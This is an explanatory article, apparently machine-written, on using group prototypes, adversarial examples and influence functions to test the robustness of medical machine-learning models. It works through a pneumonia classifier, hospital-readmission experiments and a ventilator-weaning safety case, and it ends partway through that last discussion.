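# Prototypes, adversarial examples and influential training examples in testing the robustness of medical AI

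## Three kinds of example and what they can show about a medical model

Example-based explanation methods are ways to study a machine-learning model through individual cases instead of its internal calculations. In medicine, a case is usually one patient's data, such as an X-ray, a tissue slide or a row of measurements from a hospital record. Three kinds of case help developers find where a model is unreliable. A *group prototype* is a real or learned example that represents a group, such as a diagnosis, a patient subgroup or one hospital's data. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model's prediction wrong. An *influential training example* is a training case whose removal or reweighting would noticeably change the model or one of its predictions.

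A medical model's *robustness* is how far its predictions stay correct when the inputs, the patients or the hospital differ from those in its training data. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) identified eight concepts of robustness across 274 studies, including robustness to missing data, wrong labels in the training data (label noise), new hospitals or populations, and deliberate attacks. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so testing it with one kind of example leaves much of its robustness untested.

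### A classifier with two measurements

Suppose a hospital builds a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to predict pneumonia from temperature and breathing rate. The hospital expresses both in standard deviations above its patients' average, so 0 is average and 2 is high. The classifier computes a score:

score = 0.6 × temperature + 0.8 × breathing rate − 0.6

It then converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). For a patient with a temperature of 2 and a breathing rate of 1, the score is 1.4 and the probability of pneumonia is 80%. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%. On a chart of temperature against breathing rate, the points with a score of 0 form a straight line, the *decision boundary*. The classifier predicts pneumonia for patients on one side and no pneumonia for those on the other.

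Training finds the three numbers in the formula, which are called the model's parameters. The developers collect past patients with known diagnoses and choose a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. The loss for the patient above is 0.22 if she has pneumonia and 1.62 if she doesn't. The training program computes the *gradient*, the rate at which the average loss changes as each parameter increases, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this until the loss stops falling. A neural network for X-rays may have millions of parameters and a curved boundary too complex to draw, but its training follows the same steps.

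### What an average score leaves out

Training lowers a model's average error, and developers usually report average performance. Both averages can look good even when the model does badly on some patients. In one public collection of 12,047 chest X-rays, about 22% show a pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that makes it collapse. A program that always answered "no pneumothorax" would be right on about 78% of those X-rays but would miss every patient who had one.

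Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, removed that distortion by testing five models on 6,048 questions about chest X-rays, with the finding in question present in exactly half of the cases. The models take an image and a question and write an answer. MedGemma-4B was the most accurate, at 70% across seven findings. It detected 95% of cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue), but it also flagged 68% of the films without atelectasis, and it detected only 38% of the pneumothoraces. Two other models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces. Kale and Bajwa present those zeros as a failure that averages conceal. This is only half convincing, because the two models' overall accuracies, 53% and 52%, were barely above chance and would already have warned a careful buyer. MedGemma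 is a better example because its respectable 70% average conceals its weaknesses on individual findings.

Moving a model to another hospital can also introduce *domain mismatch*, a difference between the patients it is used on and those in its training data. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who says that the model with the best average performance can be the worst one for 6 to 75% of the data in a new setting. One cause of such failures is the *shortcut*, a feature that goes with the diagnosis in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. Some of the pneumothorax films in ChestX-ray14, the dataset used in Kale and Bajwa's main test, were taken after treatment and show the chest drain. A model that learned to detect drains would do well on these films but fail on untreated patients.

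Developers can report accuracy for each group instead of a single overall figure. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses the average of the group accuracies and the accuracy of the worst group, because large groups dominate overall accuracy. But somebody has to name the groups first, and individual cases can point to a group that nobody thought of.

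### What developers ask with each kind of example

Developers use group prototypes to test whether the model handles typical cases. They pick a few typical patients with pneumonia and a few without, run the model on them and look for errors. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes doing the same with *criticisms*, which are real examples that the chosen prototypes represent badly, often outliers or borderline cases. An error on a prototype is worrying because many patients resemble it. An error on a criticism may concern only one unusual patient, or it may be the first sign of a group that the prototypes missed.

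*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) describes prototypes as cases that the model predicts well and criticisms as cases that it predicts badly. Testing a model on prototypes defined this way is circular, because no model could fail on them. Developers who want to find weaknesses should choose prototypes for how well they represent the data and only then look at the predictions. Even then, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that prototypes drawn mostly from the majority group may be uninformative for minority patients. A model could pass a test on such prototypes because it performs well on the majority group, which can also give it a good average.

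An adversarial example shows how small a change can flip a model's prediction. On an X-ray, the change can be too faint for a radiologist to see. The disease is still there, so the new prediction is wrong. This works less well on tables of measurements, where a different temperature may describe a different patient, for whom the new prediction could be correct. In Balendran and colleagues' review, about 90% of the work on adversarial attacks concerned neural networks for images.

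The third kind of example, the influential training example, is used to find which training data caused a prediction. The usual measure is the *influence score*, the estimated rate at which the loss on a test case changes as one training example gains weight. A training example with a positive score is harmful, because giving it more weight makes the test prediction worse, and one with a negative score is helpful. Developers could also measure influence by deleting one patient at a time and retraining the model, but this takes far too long with a large dataset. The influence function, a formula from statistics, estimates the effect without retraining.

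Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that an influential example need not be representative. Suppose the pneumonia classifier's training data include a patient with a temperature of −2 and a breathing rate of −1 whose record lists pneumonia. The classifier gives her a 7% chance of having it. Her loss is 2.67, and her contribution to the gradient is almost five times that of the typical patient with values of 2 and 1. No sensible method would choose her as a prototype, yet she pulls on the boundary harder than patients who would make good ones. How far the boundary moves also depends on how firmly the other patients hold it in place. A clerk may have entered the wrong diagnosis, or she may be frail and not run a fever. The influence score is the same either way, so someone has to check the record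 to decide whether to correct the label or look for more patients like her.

Most explanations of medical models identify important features instead of giving examples. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, and a feature score rates the influence of a measurement such as temperature. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) contrasts asking which features matter with asking which past patients a case resembles. Heatmaps are limited as tests. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that a heatmap cannot show whether a model relied on a chance association or sound reasoning, even when the coloured region looks plausible.

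*Counterfactual examples* are harder to tell apart from adversarial ones. A counterfactual example is a patient's data with a few features plausibly changed so that the prediction flips. Poché and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, since both come from a search for a small change that gives a different result. The purpose matters to a doctor because an adversarial example always produces an error, while a counterfactual example can show something useful about the patient's case. If the feverish patient above had been breathing much more slowly, the classifier would have predicted no pneumonia, and it might well have been right.

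### Who uses them, and when

Jia and colleagues divide the development of a medical model into four phases: data management, choice of algorithm, model learning, and verification and validation. The decision to deploy comes next, then use on patients. They place prototypes in data management, where these examples give developers an overview of a large dataset and can help when one diagnosis is far rarer than another. In one experiment they cite, a model trained on well-chosen prototypes did better than one trained on the whole dataset.

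Developers use adversarial and influential examples during model learning. In adversarial training, they add adversarial examples to the training data so that the same small changes no longer mislead the model. To debug the model with influential examples, they take a test patient whom the model got wrong, find the training patients most responsible for the error, and check whether those patients are mislabeled or whether the test patient belongs to a group that the training data barely cover. Hospital experts cannot recheck every label in a large dataset, so a list of the most influential cases also gives them a place to start. Counterfactual examples come later in the scheme, during validation and clinical use.

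The scheme is approximate. Poché and colleagues describe finding a model's errors by running it on prototypes, which is only possible after training, and Jia and colleagues accept that prototypes can also represent what a model has learned.

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a slightly earlier paper from the same group at the University of York, listed eight classes of people and organisations with an interest in a model, from patients to insurers, and matched methods to the needs of most of them. Adversarial and influential examples appear for only two, the regulator who decides on approval and the company that puts the system forward and may also have developed it. Both need them before deployment. For a clinician deciding whether to act on a prediction, McDermid and colleagues suggest models simple enough to read directly, or counterfactual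 explanations, because adversarial and influential examples do more to make a model robust than to explain what it has just predicted. This seems broadly right, since a regulator can refuse a model and a developer can retrain it, but a doctor treating a patient can do neither.

But the evidence for this view is thin. McDermid and colleagues drew on their own experience with developers, industry and regulators, called their table illustrative, and wanted empirical studies to follow. Balendran and colleagues give them some support, observing that adversarial examples come from people who build or validate models and that clinicians don't encounter them in practice. The question is more open for prototypes, which the 2021 table leaves out. Jia and colleagues thought prototypes might help clinicians but noted that researchers had often tried them on laypeople.

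### How far away is the boundary?

An adversarial example involves a slight change, and Jia and colleagues list four ways to measure its size. L0 counts the features that changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change in any one feature. The patient from the earlier example has a temperature of 2, a breathing rate of 1 and a score of 1.4. Each change below brings her exactly to the decision boundary, and a slightly larger one flips the prediction.

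| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate down 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Both measurements down 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Temperature down 0.84, breathing rate down 1.12 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.40 | 1.12 |

The first change is the smallest by L0 and L1, the second by L∞, and the third by L2. L1 favours changes to few features, so it tends to produce counterfactual examples that a doctor can understand. L∞ does not limit how many features change, so it allows every pixel of an X-ray to shift slightly at once, and thousands of tiny shifts can add up to a large change in the score. Jia and colleagues lean towards L2 for judging robustness because earlier work found that a model robust by L2 is also robust by the other measures.

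They also argue that a model is more robust the further an input lies from the nearest version that flips the prediction, and that developers can turn this distance into a robustness score. But the flip a tester finds may not be the nearest one, so it gives only an upper bound on the distance. Suppose the tester changes only the temperature. When it is 3 below its original value, the patient's score is −0.4 and the prediction has flipped, so the boundary is at most 3 away. The true L2 distance is 1.4.

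A failed search proves even less. If the tester had stopped after lowering the temperature by 2, the score would still have been 0.2 and the prediction would not have flipped. The tester might then have reported that the prediction holds for changes of up to 2, although a change of just over 1.4 in the right direction flips it. For a straight boundary, the exact distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 1 here. Neural networks have no such simple formula, and any search covers only a tiny part of the possible changes, so a better search may later find a flip that an earlier one missed. Showing that no flip exists within a given distance requires a mathematical proof. Jia and colleagues recommend such formal methods as a complement to examples, and mention tools that can handle networks with millions of neurons.

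The same caution applies when distance is measured by the number of features changed. Jia and colleagues generated three counterfactual examples for one patient on a ventilator. The one with the fewest changes altered five features, which they took as a sign of robustness. This example shows that five changes are enough to alter the model's prediction, but fewer might also be enough. They acknowledge that one patient is too few to judge the model by.

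Distance from the boundary also measures how stable a prediction is, not whether it is correct. In Kale and Bajwa's pneumothorax test, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL output "no" for all 864 films, half of which showed the condition. A tester who made small changes to those films and counted flips could have rated both models as very stable. In pathology, Innani and colleagues distinguish slides close to the boundary from slides unlike anything in the training data. An unfamiliar slide may lie far from the boundary, which makes its prediction hard to flip even if it is little better than a guess.

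## Hospital readmission: tracing errors to a few training patients

A readmission model predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital soon after going home. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, deliberately damaged the training data of a model that predicted readmission within 30 days, then tested whether they could use influence scores to find the damage. They used a public dataset that Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, extracted from the records of 130 US hospitals. It contains 101,766 stays of 1 to 14 days by people with diabetes between 1999 and 2008.

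### Twenty missing children

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, the same type of classifier as in the pneumonia example, on 20,000 patients. Each patient had 127 features, such as age, race, length of stay and test results. One feature equalled 1 for young children and 0 for everyone else.

Only 24 of the patients were children under 10, and 3 of them had been readmitted within 30 days. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, which raised the readmission rate among children in the training data from 12.5% to 75% (three of the remaining four). The test data kept the usual mix of readmitted and other children. This created a domain mismatch confined to one small group, and the model misclassified many of the test children, though Koh and Liang don't say how many. The model's average score would hardly have changed, because only about one patient in 800 was a child.

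They first looked at the coefficients, the numbers by which the model multiplies each feature. The child indicator did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient. A coefficient shows how much a feature changes the prediction, but not how many patients the coefficient is based on.

Koh and Liang then randomly picked one child whom the model had got wrong and computed every training patient's influence score on that child's loss. The four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The three readmitted children had large positive scores and the fourth had a large negative one, where positive means harmful, as defined earlier (Koh and Liang report the score with the opposite sign). They also estimated how the test child's loss would respond to small changes in the training children's features, and the child indicator accounted for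 much of the effect.

The coefficients alone were a weak baseline, though. A statistician would also have checked their standard errors, and the one for a feature that only four patients shared was probably large. A table of readmissions by age group would have shown immediately that three of the four children were readmitted. Influence scores have the advantage that the developer doesn't have to think of age first, provided that an affected child is among the errors they examine.

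### From retraining to a formula

*Leave-one-out retraining*, which deletes one patient at a time and trains the model again, would take about 20,000 training runs on the readmission data. The influence function replaces these runs with one calculation on the existing model.

Write θ for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on a training patient z, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n training patients. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that make R as small as possible. Now give patient z a little extra weight, ε. The new parameters minimise a slightly different quantity:

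R(θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

Each patient already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n deletes z. The derivation finds the rate of change for a tiny ε and assumes that this rate holds all the way to −1/n.

At a minimum the gradient is zero. The new parameters therefore satisfy

∇R(θ) + ε × ∇L(z, θ) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Let Δ be the difference between the new parameters and the old ones. The gradient of R was zero at the old parameters, so at the new ones it is approximately HΔ. Here H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which records how fast each part of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. Since Δ is itself tiny, the gradient of L in the other term can keep its old value. This gives

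HΔ + ε × ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) measures patient z's pull on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters. The same pull moves the parameters far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it curves steeply, because moving them there would quickly raise the loss on the other patients.

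One more step connects the parameters to the test patient. By the chain rule, the test loss changes at a rate equal to its own gradient multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move:

influence score = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The ᵀ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products to get a single number. Deleting z should change the test loss by about −1/n times the score.

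For logistic regression, this formula takes a form that explains why the four children stood out. With y = +1 for one outcome, y = −1 for the other and x for a patient's features, Koh and Liang's expression is

score = −(y_test × y) × p_test × p × (x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x)

Here p_test and p are the probabilities that the model gave to the wrong outcome for the test patient and the training patient. If the model predicts a training patient's outcome confidently and correctly, p is close to 0 and that patient has almost no influence. The last factor compares the features of the two patients and gives more weight to features that vary little in the training data. Nearly every training patient had a 0 for the child indicator, so its coefficient depended almost entirely on the four children, and each of them had a large influence on the prediction for another child. The sign of the influence depends on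 whether the training patient and the test patient had the same outcome. The three readmitted children had the opposite outcome to the test child, so their influence was harmful, while the fourth child's was helpful.

### A worked example with five hospital stays

Suppose a much simpler model predicts length of stay with one parameter, θ, the number of days it predicts for everybody. The training data are stays of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 days, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(θ − stay)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the model predicts 5 days. Each stay's gradient is 5 minus its length, and each second derivative is 1, so H = 1.

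The 13-day stay has a gradient of 5 − 13 = −8, so extra weight on it raises the prediction at a rate of 8. For a test patient who stayed 3 days, the gradient of the test loss is 5 − 3 = 2, so the influence score of the 13-day stay is 2 × 8 = +16. Deleting that stay changes its weight by −1/5, so the estimated change in the prediction is 8 × (−1/5) = −1.6, which lowers it to 3.4. Retraining on the other four stays gives their mean, 3.0.

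| Deleted stay | Influence score | Estimated prediction | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | −6 | 5.6 | 5.75 |
| 3 days (either one) | −4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 4 days | −2 | 5.2 | 5.25 |
| 13 days | +16 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The 13-day stay is the only one that worsens the prediction for this test patient, but nothing suggests it is a mistake. Strack and colleagues' data include stays of up to 14 days, with an average of about 4. Deleting it would improve the prediction for most patients but remove the only evidence about long stays.

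### Why the estimate falls short

Every estimate in the table is too small by the same proportion because the formula uses the Hessian of the full dataset, but deleting a stay also removes its share of the curvature. Without the 13-day stay, four stays contribute to the curvature instead of five. Dividing the pull of 8 by 4 instead of 5 gives a change of 2.0, which is exactly what retraining produces.

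*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) builds this correction into the method by dividing each estimated change by 1 − h, where h is the example's *leverage*, here its share of the curvature. The 13-day stay has a leverage of 1/5, so its estimated change of 1.6 becomes 1.6 / 0.8 = 2.0. The correction is exact in this case because the squared error has the same curvature everywhere. In logistic regression, the curvature changes with the parameters, so a small error remains.

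The score, by contrast, overestimates the change in the test loss. The loss is ½ × 2² = 2 before the deletion. The score implies a fall of 16/5 = 3.2, which is impossible because this loss can't go below zero. It actually falls by 2. The formula extends the slope of the test loss in a straight line, while the real curve flattens out as the prediction approaches 3 days. The scores still rank the five stays correctly, and developers mostly need the ranking.

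With thousands of patients, each one usually has so little leverage that the correction hardly matters. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested logistic regressions on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, deleting between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. Their corrected estimates closely matched the results of retraining, while the ordinary estimates were typically too small. The gap was small when the examples far outnumbered the parameters or when regularisation, a penalty in the loss that keeps coefficients small, was strong.

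Although the readmission model seems safe by this standard, with 127 features and almost 20,000 patients, only four of those patients provide information about the child coefficient. Unless regularisation constrained that coefficient, each of the four would supply roughly a quarter of the curvature in that direction, and the ordinary formula would capture only about three quarters of a child's effect. This probably didn't harm Koh and Liang's diagnosis, because the correction would only have raised the children's estimated influence further above everyone else's.

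### Avoiding the full Hessian

With 127 coefficients, the Hessian has about 16,000 entries, and a computer can invert it quickly. For a neural network with a million parameters, it would have a trillion entries, too many to invert directly. Koh and Liang avoid computing the inverse because the formula needs only its product with the gradient of the test loss. If v is that gradient, the product is s = H⁻¹v. Finding s takes the most computation, but a program has to do it only once per test patient. It can then score each training patient by taking the dot product of s with that patient's gradient and reversing the sign.

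Finding s means solving Hs = v, which can be done using *Hessian-vector products*. Multiplying H by a vector gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in that vector's direction. Software can compute this rate directly, without writing down H, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

Koh and Liang use these products in two ways. One is conjugate gradients, a standard method that improves a guess for s step by step, but each step goes through the whole training set. The other is a random estimate that uses one training patient per step. It starts with s = v and repeats the update

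new s = v + old s − H × old s

with the second derivatives of a single, randomly chosen patient standing in for H. Suppose there is one parameter, every patient's second derivative is 0.5, and v is 1. The successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer of 1 / 0.5 = 2. The updates settle down only if the curvature isn't too large, so the developer may have to scale down the loss first. Koh and Liang found this much faster than conjugate gradients. On a set of 55,000 images of handwritten digits, it gave accurate scores without even using every image.

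### What the derivation assumes

The derivation starts from a zero gradient, so training must have reached the minimum. The loss must have second derivatives and be strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, so there is only one minimum and H has an inverse. Logistic regression normally meets these conditions, at least with some regularisation. Deep neural networks don't meet them, so their influence scores are less dependable.

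The change must also be small. Deleting one patient from 20,000 is usually a small change, but Koh, Ang and colleagues warn in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that deleting a large group can change a model significantly. This is a problem for domain mismatch, because the developer often suspects a whole hospital or age group. Koh and Liang leave open how to measure the effect of all the patients from one hospital.

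They compared their estimates with actual retraining on the handwritten digits. For a logistic regression, they deleted each of the 500 most influential images in turn, and the estimated changes in the test loss closely matched the real ones. They also tried a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative doesn't exist. The estimates were far too large at first, but when they replaced the corner with a smooth curve for the influence calculation only, the correlation with retraining was 0.95. They report no such comparison for the readmission model, although four retraining runs, one for each child, would have been a useful check.

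### Extending the method to tree models

Many models for hospital records use decision trees, whose predictions can jump when a patient crosses a threshold. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 50, until each one reaches a *leaf*, which holds a number. *Gradient-boosted decision trees* add up the numbers from many trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. These models usually do better than logistic regression on tables of data, although the difference can be slight. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reports accuracies of about 65% for boosted trees and 64% for logistic regression on Strack and colleagues' diabetes data.

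The influence function doesn't apply directly, because the questions in a tree don't change smoothly. As a patient loses weight in the training data, a question stays the same for a while and then suddenly becomes a different one. Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, deal with this by assuming that the questions stay fixed and only the numbers in the leaves change. They offer two methods:

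- *LeafRefit* deletes the patient and recalculates the leaf values. A new value in an early tree alters the errors that later trees have to correct, so the method goes through all the trees in order.
- *LeafInfluence* calculates the rate at which the leaf values change as the patient gains weight. It is the tree version of the influence function.

Suppose the five hospital stays are in one leaf, whose value is their mean. When the 13-day stay is removed, LeafRefit averages the other four and gets 3.0. LeafInfluence calculates a rate of 1.6, which gives 3.4 if a developer uses it to estimate the effect of a full deletion. But the tree may contain a split that was chosen only because of the 13-day patient. Retraining would then produce a different tree, with different patients in the leaf, and neither method would account for that change.

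Sharchilev and colleagues measured how much this matters on a dataset about people's incomes. They compared each method's ranking of training examples with the ranking it was meant to reproduce, using a measure that equals 1 for a perfect match. LeafRefit scored 1.00 against leave-one-out retraining when deleting an example left the questions unchanged, but only 0.10 when the questions changed. LeafInfluence scored 1.00 in both situations, but its target was the rate of change for a shift in weight too tiny to alter any question. Its perfect score shows that the calculation is correct, but is little evidence of what would happen if somebody deleted the patient.

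### Missing readmissions among patients in their forties

Sharchilev and colleagues then adapted Koh and Liang's experiment, using 20,000 stays for training and the other 81,766 for testing. This time the affected group was much larger, and they removed patients who *had* returned. Among patients aged 40 to 49, 169 of 1,853 were readmissions before the deletion. The paper reports 17 of 1,601 afterward, but 1,601 is probably a misprint for 1,701, because the training set shrank by 152, from 20,000 to 19,848. With that correction, the readmission rate in this group fell from 9.1% to 1.0%, while the rate in the whole training set only fell from 10.7% to 10.0%.

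They divided the training patients into four groups by age and outcome, took up to 100 from each, and calculated their average influence on the loss for test patients in their forties. These results are for the most thorough version of each method, and positive values again mean harmful influence. The two methods measure different quantities, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Training patients | LeafRefit | LeafInfluence |
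|---|---|---|
| Aged 40–49, readmitted | −0.384 | −0.511 |
| Aged 40–49, not readmitted | 0.146 | 0.010 |
| Other ages, readmitted | 0.124 | −0.011 |
| Other ages, not readmitted | 0.137 | 0.001 |

The 17 remaining readmitted patients in their forties were by far the most helpful, and faster, rougher versions of both methods gave the same result. Similarly, in Koh and Liang's experiment, the one helpful child was the only one left of the kind they had deleted. A very helpful training patient can therefore be a sign that the data need more patients like them. Koh and Liang's three harmful children are a less direct sign of the same shortage. Their records were correct, and they were harmful only because they were so few and so unusual.

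Sharchilev and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that deleting patients in their forties who had not returned would improve the model. LeafRefit gives these patients a score of 0.146, almost the same as it gives patients of other ages, who had nothing to do with the fault. With LeafInfluence, the difference is in the expected direction but very small compared with the −0.511 in the first row.

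Each of the 101,766 records is a hospital stay, and some patients have several. For their analysis, Strack and colleagues kept only each patient's first stay and excluded deaths and discharges to hospices, which left 69,984 stays. The training and test sets in the tree experiment add up to the full 101,766, so some test patients may have had other stays in the training data. A high influence score could then come from the same person's earlier visit.

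Later work makes LeafRefit and LeafInfluence look less practical. Sharchilev and colleagues reported that the two methods ran much faster than retraining, but when Brophy and colleagues compared eight methods on 22 datasets, both took longer to set up than leave-one-out retraining. Brophy's team ran them only on the 13 smaller datasets, which did not include the diabetes data. LeafRefit was usually the best at finding the examples behind a single prediction, but LeafInfluence matched leave-one-out retraining poorly. The team's own method, BoostIn, goes tree by tree and adds up a training example's effects in the leaves it shares with the test case. It was about 10,000 times as fast as LeafInfluence and on average at least as good in most tests.

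Leave-one-out retraining always identifies the single most influential example, because it measures the effect of deleting each example on its own. But deleting its top two examples had less effect on average than deleting only the first. Deleting even one example can change the structure of the trees, so a ranking made beforehand may no longer hold. The methods that ignore these changes did better for a developer looking for a group of patients behind an error.

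### What a planted fault can prove

When researchers plant a fault, they can check whether a method finds it. This is rarely possible with real data, because nobody has a list of the patients responsible for each error. Koh and Liang's result is strong evidence that influence scores can trace an error to four patients among almost 20,000. Sharchilev and colleagues' result is good evidence that the approach also works for tree-based models.

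The experiments are much weaker evidence that a developer would have found either fault without already knowing about it. Koh and Liang began with a child whom the model had misclassified. Sharchilev and colleagues tested only patients in their forties and sorted the training data by age and outcome, the two properties that defined their fault. A developer in a hospital would begin with many errors. In Brophy and colleagues' version of the diabetes data, boosted trees got about 35% of the test cases wrong. Very few of these errors would have involved a child, and most presumably had no simple cause in the training data.

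Neither study reported influence scores for a model trained on the undamaged data. With all 24 children present, each would have had less influence, but they might still have ranked well above the adults for a test child. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how a developer should tell whether high scores reflect a domain mismatch or the ordinary effect of belonging to a small group.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the case where the flaw is unknown, using shortcuts instead of missing patients. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees, and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. When they ran the influence function on a test image with the added signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained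 it too. When the test image lacked the signal, the rankings from the faulty model and a sound one were statistically indistinguishable. This comparison was crude because it only counted how many top-ranked images shared the test image's class, and a person might notice a tag that this count ignores.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who saw influential training images gave both the sound model and the faulty one a median rating of 3, even when the researchers had told them about possible shortcuts. People who saw only the predictions gave the faulty model a 4. The training images seem to have made participants more cautious about both models without helping them tell the two apart. Clinicians looking at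 patients' records might do better, but that remains to be tested.

Neither readmission study repaired its model. Koh and Liang could have put the 20 children back and retrained, but this would only have reversed their own change. Deleting the three harmful records would have left one child in the training data, and the model might have learned that children are never readmitted. Sharchilev and colleagues did test deletion on three non-medical datasets after flipping some of the labels. Removing the most harmful training examples reduced the loss on the targeted test case, but with the roughest approximations it made the model worse on the test set as a whole for two of the three datasets. For a hospital with too few children in its data, the better repair is to add more of them, but influence scores can rank only the patients it already has.

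## Ventilator weaning: training patients as evidence in a safety argument

The readmission experiments used planted faults, so the researchers knew what the influence scores should show. Jia and colleagues had no known answer to check against. They were building a model to help doctors decide when to take a patient off a ventilator, and used the scores to help decide whether to train it on patients who later went back on one. They included the result in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

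### The model and its patients

A mechanical ventilator breathes for a patient through a tube in the windpipe. Getting the patient off it is called weaning, and taking the tube out is called extubation. If doctors extubate too early, they may have to put the tube back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient risks pneumonia and other complications. Jia and colleagues define *extubation failure* as having to put the tube back within 48 hours.

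*Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) uses data from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The team started with 8,860 admissions and kept 2,299. They excluded more than half (4,643) because a feature was missing or obviously wrong. They also excluded patients who died in hospital, 137 who were ventilated for less than 8 hours, and 249 with an extubation failure. They turned each remaining stay into hourly records of 25 features, such as heart rate, sedation level and ventilator settings. For each hour, the model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a number above 0.5 means that the patient should stay on the ventilator for the next hour.

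The model is a convolutional neural network, a design best known from image analysis. In the 2022 study its AUC was 0.923, and the next best model, logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.827. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Jia and colleagues chose the network for its higher AUC, although doctors can't read it directly as they can a logistic regression.

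The network's real advantage may be smaller. In the 2021 paper, its accuracy was 86%, against 82% for logistic regression and 87% for a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). Each of the five alternatives also had an AUC within one percentage point of its recall, the share of true cases that a model finds. This would happen if the team had calculated those AUCs from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities, which usually lowers an AUC. The network doesn't show this pattern, since its AUC was 0.94 and its recall was 86%. The 2022 paper gives somewhat different AUCs and no recall, so readers can't repeat the check on the newer figures.

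### Two networks disagree about one patient

Doctors had decided that the patients whose extubation failed were ready to come off the ventilator, and some of those decisions were probably premature. A model trained on those decisions might learn to extubate too early. To test this, Jia and colleagues trained network A without these patients and network B with all of them. The paper describes B's accuracy only as slightly changed, but Jia's doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), which covers the same experiment, reports that it was slightly lower.

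The team then randomly picked one test case from those on which the two networks disagreed. Network A correctly predicted that the patient should stay on the ventilator, while network B predicted that the patient was ready to come off. Adversarial examples are hard to make for tables of measurements, so the team used influential examples to debug the model. They used Koh and Liang's method to compute the influence of every training example on this prediction, then examined the 15 most helpful and 15 most harmful. Three of the harmful examples came from patients with an extubation failure. Among the most influential examples from that group, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues concluded that these patients could make the model more likely to recommend extubation too early, excluded them, and took network A forward to the next phase.

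### What three out of 15 can show

The choice of test case determined much of the result in advance. The two networks differed in that B had trained on the group and A had not, and B was wrong on this case where A was right. Unless they disagreed because of the randomness of training, which can make even networks with identical data disagree, training on the group must have harmed this prediction. The influence scores were therefore used to explain an error that the retraining had already linked to the group.

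One test case can't show whether these patients are more often helpful or harmful, because a different case could have given the opposite answer. Suppose the two networks disagree on 100 test hours and A is right on 55 of them. There are only two possible answers, so B is right on the other 45. B's accuracy would be slightly lower, as Jia found, but a developer who picked one of those 45 hours would probably find that the same patients were helpful.

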